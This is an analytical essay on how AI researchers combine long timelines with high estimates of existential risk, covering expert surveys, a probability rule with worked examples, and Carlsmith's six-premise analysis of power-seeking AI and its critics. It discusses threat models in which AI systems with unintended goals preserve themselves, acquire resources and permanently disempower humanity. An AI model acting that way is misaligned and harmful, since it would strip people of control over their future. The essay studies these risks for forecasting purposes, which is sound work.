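# High risk estimates and long timelines: how AI researchers combine them, and what surveys show

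## What timelines and risk estimates measure

Researchers who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate when machines will be able to do most human work and how likely such machines are to bring disaster on humanity. Some combine a late date with a high risk. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this combination in a 2012–2013 survey of 170 people, most of them computer scientists. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2040 (the medians of the four groups surveyed ranged from 2040 to 2050) and a 90% chance that it would exist by 2075. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

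In their questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could practise "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, and they avoided existing terms that would tie the questions to one school of thought. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. For the impact, they told respondents to assume that the machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

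They put these questions to four rather different groups.

| Group | Replies | Even odds by (median) | "On balance bad" (mean) | "Existential catastrophe" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
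| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences organised or hosted by one or both of the authors, and those people were far more worried about existential catastrophe than the Greek researchers or the most cited authors. The figure of one in three also includes outcomes that were bad on balance but not catastrophic. Senior technical researchers gave the worst case a probability of 8%, and their median date was 2050. The puzzle of high risk estimates combined with long timelines remains, but it is less pronounced in these figures.

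The survey also has smaller limitations. Twenty-eight people answered "never" for the 90% mark, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians, which makes the median date for 90% somewhat earlier than it should be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire biased. To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away too, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email. They got three more replies, which showed no sign of later dates but were too few to settle much. They described their aim as gauging opinion, not producing well-founded predictions.

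The pairing predates 2012. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. A quarter of them thought computing at the level of adult human intelligence was more than fifty years off, a larger share than chose any nearer date. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

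### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when a given level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the AI exists. This leaves out the chance that it arrives much earlier. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents' median answer was 2040 for a 50% chance but 2022 for a 10% chance, only about ten years after they responded.

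The same can be true of a much later median. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster sees a chance of just over 1% that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most tasks, arrives in each of the next ten years. For each later year the chance is about 2.4%, and every yearly figure assumes that AGI has not arrived already. These chances compound to 10% by the end of 2036, 50% by the end of 2060 and 90% by about 2126. Someone who heard only the median, 2060, would miss the 10% chance of AGI within a decade and might treat it as a problem for the next generation. A flat 2% chance every year also gives a median of about 2060, with a higher chance, 18%, of AGI within ten years.

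In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their forecast over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much and none of them is in a position to dismiss the others. One of Ord's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario and a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. Someone with strong reasons to trust one line of evidence over the others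 can fairly hold a narrower range. A single number can still mislead, because most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean something between three and five.

A date also means little unless the event it refers to is specified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Even when the event is the arrival of a capable machine, definitions of "capable" vary. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define "transformative AI" as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and they place it somewhat above AGI. Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines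 that can do most professions at the level of a typical worker. The research group AI Impacts adopted the term for its own surveys but required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A later date in an AI Impacts survey than in Müller and Bostrom's therefore need not mean that researchers have become more pessimistic about progress.

### Existential catastrophe and P(doom)

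An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into extinction, permanent disempowerment and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Deaths alone are a poor measure of these outcomes, because it would also be an existential catastrophe if machines governed a healthy human population forever and people had no way to take back control.

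Researchers who fear such an outcome mostly worry about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Growiec and Prettner set out the usual argument. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, and a system with almost any open-ended goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with people. Its makers cannot specify the right goal because nobody can state human values exactly, and training may produce a different goal from the one they specified. People could also deliberately misuse AI, for instance to design a biological weapon. And humans might lose control without an attack if firms and governments keep handing decisions to machines because their competitors do, until they can no longer take those decisions back.

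P(doom) is an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand on internet forums, apparently in 2009, and became widely known in 2023. People often give the number without saying what counts as doom. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), gave two estimates that a newspaper could report as his P(doom). He put the probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up" its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the probability of outright extinction as a result of building it at about 20%.

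Christiano's figures are conditional on somebody building powerful AI. An unconditional figure also accounts for the chance that nobody does. Growiec and Prettner write p(doom) for the overall probability and p(doom|TAI) for the probability once transformative AI exists. People giving estimates in interviews and online posts seldom distinguish the two so carefully. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of doom if artificial superintelligence is created. A month earlier Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Irving's assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, while Hubinger's counts only extinction, and only if it happens by about 2036.

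The horizon of a risk estimate is the date by which an event must happen to count. According to Growiec and Prettner, people who quote a P(doom) typically mean extinction within the twenty-first century, but some use horizons of ten or a hundred years, and others give none. The choice of horizon makes a large difference for anyone with a late timeline. A researcher with a median of 2060 can give a small chance of catastrophe by 2035 and a large one over the long run without changing their mind.

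Müller and Bostrom's 31% is conditional and open-ended. They told respondents to assume the machine would exist and asked about its effect on humanity "in the long run". Respondents who expected it in 2025 and those who expected it in 2100 were therefore answering the same question, and a late date was no reason to give a lower estimate. If they had been asked for the probability of catastrophe by 2030, with no assumption about arrival, respondents with late dates would have had to give a lower number. Part of the puzzle comes from comparing arrival dates with a probability that doesn't depend on them.

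### What counts as a long timeline

The meaning of a "long" timeline has changed along with the forecasts. In *Rising Tide*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) described the debate before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. People with short timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might be ten or twenty years away, and that preparations should start immediately because they could take just as long. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within about thirty years, and preferred to work on the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. In 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, because the claim seemed bold at the time.

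Ten years later, the labels refer to much nearer dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls timelines short if AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, medium if by 2035 and long if by 2045. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, host Rob Wiblin treats the mid-2030s as the long case and remarks that "even long timelines are ridiculously short now". A forecast of human-level AI in 2035 would therefore have counted as short in 2015 but is now close to long.

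The shift is clearest among people who follow AI closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Toner's essay described only tech circles. The commenter said that a room full of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and had answered "not in our lifetimes". Dates in the large expert surveys are also still around mid-century.

As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a professional a day or more, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. AI still does worse at messy practical work than at tasks with a clear right answer. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

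Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the chance at a little under half. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. People with long timelines have usually doubted the next step, from automated research to AI that outdoes experts at virtually everything, because such AI may need data from other fields, and collecting it takes time. Someone can therefore accept that AI will soon do most of the work of building AI and still hold a long timeline.

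## Whether the two estimates are consistent

A long timeline and a high estimate of risk can both be right. The timeline limits how much of the risk can come before a given date, but it doesn't determine how dangerous AGI will be when it arrives. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining the two estimates and checking whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent.

### The rule

To find the chance of an AI catastrophe by some year T, divide the time until T into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that catastrophe follows by T if it does. Add up the results. Then add the risk from AI that falls short of AGI, which matters in the futures where AGI has not arrived by T. In symbols:

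P(catastrophe by T) = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ + (1 − a₁ − a₂ − … − aₙ) × w

Each a is the chance that AGI arrives in one of the periods, and the r next to it is the chance of catastrophe by T given arrival in that period. The a's add up to the forecaster's chance of AGI by T. The last term is the chance that AGI has not arrived by T, multiplied by w, the chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe by T in that case.

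The r's tend to be smaller for later periods even if later AGI is no safer, because AGI that arrives in 2095 has only five years to cause a catastrophe before 2100. They may also differ because the world becomes better or worse prepared over time. But if catastrophe follows soon after AGI arrives, the danger is the same at every arrival date, and weaker AI adds almost no risk, the formula reduces to the chance of AGI by T multiplied by the conditional risk.

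### Two invented forecasters

Forecaster A gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, 50% by 2060 and 80% by 2100, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AGI arrives. Forecaster B gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and 95% by 2100, and puts the risk at 10%. Under the short version of the rule, A's chance of catastrophe by 2040 is 20% × 30%, or 6%, and B's is 80% × 10%, or 8%. By 2100, A's chance rises to 24% and B's to 9.5%.

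So A's P(doom) is much higher than B's, but A sees less danger than B in the next fourteen years. If both spread the chance of arrival evenly between the dates they gave, A's total risk overtakes B's in about 2045. Most of B's risk comes early because B thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2040 and that the outcome will be clear soon after it arrives.

A can honestly give a P(doom) of 6% (by 2040), 24% (by 2100) or 30% (if somebody builds AGI). B's corresponding answers are 8%, 9.5% and 10%. Comparing A's 30% with B's 8% would wrongly suggest that A sees more danger before 2040.

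### Numbers that do not fit

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2040 but only a 20% chance of AGI by 2040. Even if AGI were certain to bring immediate catastrophe, it could account for only 20 of the 25 percentage points. The other five have to come from weaker AI in the 80% of futures without AGI, so w has to be at least 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%. With a conditional risk like A's 30%, AGI accounts for only six points, and w has to be about 24%. The forecaster would then have to believe that AI short of AGI is nearly as dangerous as AGI. Someone could believe that, but then AGI's arrival date would be a poor guide to when the danger begins.

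How plausible this reconciliation is depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. If the term covers only machines that do every job better and more cheaply than people, AI might be able to design pathogens or take over computer networks long before AGI arrives, so w could be large. Under a looser definition, the most dangerous systems would count as AGI, and weaker AI would account for less of the risk.

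The same check works on opinions that come without a timeline. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) remarked in an October blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, that in some circles it is "not an extreme position" to give a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years. Anyone who holds that position must also give at least a 30% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by late 2031. Forecaster A, who gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, could hold it only by attributing most of the risk to AI weaker than AGI.

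A risk estimate can also be too low to be consistent with a person's timeline. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 30% chance of promptly causing a catastrophe if it does, should put the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 24% or more. An estimate of 5% would be at least 19 points too low. People can easily make this mistake when they choose an overall figure by feel without asking what risk they would estimate if AGI were already here.

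### Lags, "never" and shorter timelines

Catastrophe might come well after AGI arrives, for instance through a gradual loss of control. Suppose it always comes twenty years after AGI, if it comes at all. Then A's risk by 2040 is zero, because AGI had not arrived by 2020. A's risk is 6% by 2060 and 19.5% by 2100, if A spreads the chance of arrival evenly between 2060 and 2100. A's conditional risk with no deadline is still 30%. A long enough lag would also make the estimates consistent for the forecaster who said 5% instead of 24%. It would not do so for the forecaster who gave 25% by 2040 with a 20% chance of AGI, since a lag leaves even less time for AGI to cause the harm.

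Lags may partly explain some real disagreements. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared a group worried about AI risk with a sceptical group and reported that their disagreements about the risk shrank over longer horizons. One would expect this if some of the sceptics were more doubtful that disaster would come soon than that it would come at all.

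Forecasters who think AGI may never be built also complicate the comparison. Suppose forecaster C sees a 60% chance that nobody ever builds AGI. C then has no median arrival year, because the chance of arrival never reaches 50%. C may still see a 50% chance of catastrophe if AGI is built, which makes the overall risk from AGI 40% × 50%, or 20%. That is below A's 24% by 2100, although C considers AGI far more dangerous than A does. C would have answered 50% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because its question was conditional on AGI being built.

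Someone who answers "never" when asked for the year by which AGI is 90% likely is committed only to a more than 10% chance that it never arrives. Someone who is certain that AGI is impossible can't calculate a probability conditional on AGI, because a conditional probability is the chance that both events happen divided by the chance of the condition, which here is zero. They can answer only by imagining a world they believe cannot exist.

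A forecaster who comes to expect AGI sooner can reasonably leave P(doom) unchanged if it means the risk conditional on AGI, with no time limit. But the risk by a nearby year must rise unless the conditional risk falls. Suppose the forecaster raises the chance of AGI from 20% to 60% by 2040, and from 80% to 95% by 2100. If the conditional risk stays at 30%, the risk by 2040 triples from 6% to 18%, while the risk by 2100 rises only from 24% to 28.5%. If the forecaster still gives 6% by 2040, they have cut the conditional risk to 10%, perhaps without noticing, and should have some reason to think that earlier AGI would be safer.

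### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a full calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty goals seek power over people and nobody manages to stop them. These systems have three properties, which he abbreviates as APS. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Many definitions of AGI require more than this.

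Carlsmith breaks the catastrophe into six premises about the world by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.** He drew on forecasts by his colleagues and other experts, and thought that a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident".
2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** Planning and strategic awareness look useful for many tasks, although collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead.
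3. **It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.** He expects complete alignment to be very difficult. On the other hand, testing could expose many problems, and developers have reasons not to release a system they distrust.
4. **Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.** Less careful developers would put pressure on the rest. But smaller accidents would probably come first, and people might learn from them.
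5. **This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.** A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control.
6. **That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.**

The first two premises together have a probability of 52%. Adding the third lowers this to 21%, the fourth to 14%, and the last two to about 5%.

The first premise is a timeline, a 65% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The other five multiply to 7.9%, which is the conditional risk, so the total is 65% × 7.9%, or about 5%. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the total would rise only to about 8%, and if they had a 30% chance, it would fall to 2.4%. The 7.9% also depends on the 2070 date, since systems that became feasible in 2068 would have only two years to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that a later horizon,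 or the assumption that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his estimates.

He asks readers not to put much weight on those numbers. When he used low and then high probabilities for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it already. The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

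A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the work, also pointed out that a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if one of the six premises were false. Carlsmith had treated the chance that all six are true as roughly the chance of such a catastrophe. He accepts in the report that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

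### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. In an essay a year later, he wrote that soon after releasing the report he had come to think 5% was too low. Combined with a 65% chance of APS systems by 2070, a total risk of 5% meant that he expected to be about 92% sure things would be fine once he saw machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He didn't think he would be that confident. If the 65% stayed the same, the new total implied a conditional risk of more than 15%.

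Carlsmith discusses the obvious objection to treating expected fear as evidence. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will be terrified on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. He decided to trust his later self anyway, mainly because his later self will have seen much more of what AI is like. This seems reasonable as a check on an estimate he had called unstable from the start, but it doesn't show which of the six premises he had got wrong.

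The essay also explains why a forecaster's worry can rise predictably without any mistake. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, who has run surveys of AI experts, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you expect to see a sign a mile down the river. When no sign appears, your risk rises to 10%, as you thought it probably would. Someone who expects AGI this century, but isn't certain of it, is in a similar position. As AGI becomes more certain, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe should rise towards the risk they assign if AGI arrives, and it should fall later if the danger passes.

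But if your probabilities are coherent, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will go up tenfold. Forecaster A's 24% can rise to 30% just because AGI arrives. If A jumps to 60% that day without having seen anything unexpected, A's earlier estimate of the risk conditional on AGI was too low. By this standard, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely in 2021 that he would soon double his figure. He acknowledges that he may have had new evidence or may have been wrong the first time.

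In November 2025, as he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The statement fits his 2022 figure, but he gave no date or condition, so we can't tell from it whether he has changed his mind about the timeline, the conditional risk or both.

### The dispute over multiplying many steps

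The sharpest criticism of the 5% concerned the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had warned against such calculations in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example was the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky thought that people rarely manage this, and that they judge Trump's chances at the sixth stage by how things look today, without accounting for his having survived the first five.

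Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will give it a probability of around 50%, so the answer for n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had strongly influenced it.

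Soares also objected that Carlsmith's framing requires six things to go wrong for catastrophe, so only one of them has to go right for survival. One could instead list what survival needs, such as twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares used these numbers as illustrations and did not endorse them. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022). He argued that Carlsmith's report should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. Reaching such a state is a stronger condition than getting to 2070 unharmed.

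In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith answered that some claims do require many things to be true. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, where multiplying the probabilities is the right approach. He said the skill is in working out how many steps an argument actually has. He thought the case for AI catastrophe has at least two, because the AI has to arrive and then everyone has to lose out as a result. He also noted that humanity might survive without all three items on Soares's list.

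Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. The two-step version he defends is the rule itself, which multiplies the probability of arrival by the risk conditional on arrival. Soares's criticism applies to the conditional risk, which Carlsmith built from five separate guesses, and not to the rule.

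Listing many separate ways for something to happen can also distort an estimate, in the opposite direction from multiplying a long chain of probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem. Six independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 47% chance of at least one. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, worries that very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070, rest on long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts, and on arguments that reach people through a community already inclined to look for them. Sempere still considers the risk important, and objects only to treating it as close to certain.

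When a risk estimate starts from a product of probabilities, how the writer adjusts that product can matter more than the probabilities themselves. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post, works through eleven claims, beginning with the claim that AGI isn't coming soon. The writer's probabilities for them imply a 42% chance of doom, up from 37.5% a year before. The final estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because the writer chose to discount the result less for outside considerations. The writer now gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, whose median for an AI disaster by 2050 was 0.88%.

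The forecasting company Good Judgment also collected superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's own premises, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The organisers addressed the multi-step problem by asking forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the figure they would have given outright. As a group, the superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, while their median answers for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict a gap in this direction. It is weak evidence, though, because the median answers to six questions can come from six different people, and their product need not match anybody's view.

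The same forecasters' answers suggest a lag between AGI's arrival and catastrophe. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave for catastrophe by 2070. The comparison is rough because the two questions define the AI and the disaster differently, but it suggests that they placed a good part of the danger more than a generation after arrival. They also gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith says the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he doubts that the definitions justify so large a gap. A forecaster who accepts the gap can assign a substantial probability to dangerous AI that falls short of AGI.

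Soares also gave off-the-cuff numbers for all six premises, which makes it possible to see where the three sets of estimates part ways.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
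| Nearly all humans lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product of all six | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Product without the timeline | 8% | 0.3% | 81% |

Soares's probability that dangerous systems will be feasible by 2070 is about 1.3 times Carlsmith's, and his estimate of the risk if they are feasible is about ten times Carlsmith's. Multi-step bias can't explain a difference of that size between two people who used the same six steps. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether society would recover from early failures. The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but estimated a much lower risk.

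## What surveys say about when human-level AI will arrive

Carlsmith based his timeline partly on other experts' forecasts. AI Impacts has collected such forecasts from AI researchers since 2016, in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round with published results, from October 2023. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so at least one of the dates must depend heavily on how the question was asked.

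### Who takes the survey

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. In the smaller 2022 round, they wrote to a random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17%) replied.

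The survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each made up of 5% of the addresses. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50, or the same amount for charity, for about sixteen minutes' work. The team also sent a notice in advance and at least four reminders.

Because 85% of the researchers didn't reply, the results could still be skewed if people with unusual views were keener to take part. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that any such bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could have learned more from its links to earlier surveys and the names of the organisers' institutions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything,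 and 95% of the rest finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so few of them can have had a special interest in the subject.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. These differences probably matter little for the dates, since neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as average, but correcting for their lower response rate would bring the combined date forward by only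 about a year.

These checks can't rule out every bias. Industry researchers who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered it, and comparing job titles wouldn't show that. Still, ESPAI's sample is better documented than most. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a higher response rate, 31%, but its respondents were mostly people who had attended a few specialised conferences. Grace compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%.

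### How three guesses become a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each event. Half of them, chosen at random, say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that the event will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier questionnaire that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.)

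Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's three points to estimate what the respondent thinks about the years in between. They use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at 0% at the time of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine how soon and how steeply each curve rises. They then average the probabilities on all the individual curves for every future year to get a single curve for the whole group, and publish the year in which it crosses 50%.

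The result can differ from a typical respondent's answer. Suppose three people's curves put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The third person's near-certainty raises the average to 40%, although the other two think HLMI is unlikely by then and the middle answer is only 20%.

Some respondents answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their medians, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years. A person who thinks HLMI will never be more than 50% likely therefore lowers the group's curve at every date of practical interest. The 2047 date already takes these people into account. Its only condition is that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

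The treatment of "never" answers is another reason to average probabilities rather than years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 round. Among people who named a time for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL), the mean was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

About 200 respondents said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Some respondents evidently found the format confusing or answered in a hurry, even though they work with statistics for a living.

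### All tasks and all occupations

HLMI is ESPAI's milestone for tasks, and FAOL is its milestone for occupations. The combined forecasts from the three published rounds are as follows.

| Milestone and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
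| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(For the 2016 FAOL date, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table.)

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds. The 2023 survey also added four new venues to the two original conferences, but this doesn't explain the shift, because researchers who had published at the new venues and at the original conferences gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. The FAOL median moved later by 28 years and then earlier by 48. Fewer people answer the FAOL question (202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, against 461 and 1,714 for HLMI), so its date is less stable.

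The gap between the two medians has been more than sixty years in every round. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, or come close. Under both definitions, respondents are meant to consider feasibility rather than adoption by employers, so slow uptake, regulation and customers' preference for human staff shouldn't affect their answers. Both definitions also exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

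Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could make FAOL forecasts somewhat later, though a respondent would have to expect a very serious disruption for it to add seventy years. The second difference, which looks more important, is that respondents answered questions about particular occupations before giving a date for FAOL. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go and gave a date for that too. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, healthcare and management. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate is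 likely to give a later date for all jobs.

People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt, and their answers suggest that they weren't thinking of the hardest tasks. In the 2023 results, the median date for HLMI, 2047, is earlier than the dates for automating the work of a surgeon or an AI researcher, or for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. A machine that does every task better than people would have to be able to do all of these, so 2047, taken literally, is too early to fit the same group's other forecasts. Few respondents had a chance to notice this, because the survey gives each person only some of its questions. Judging by the number of usable answers, most of those who gave a date for either HLMI or FAOL were not asked for both.

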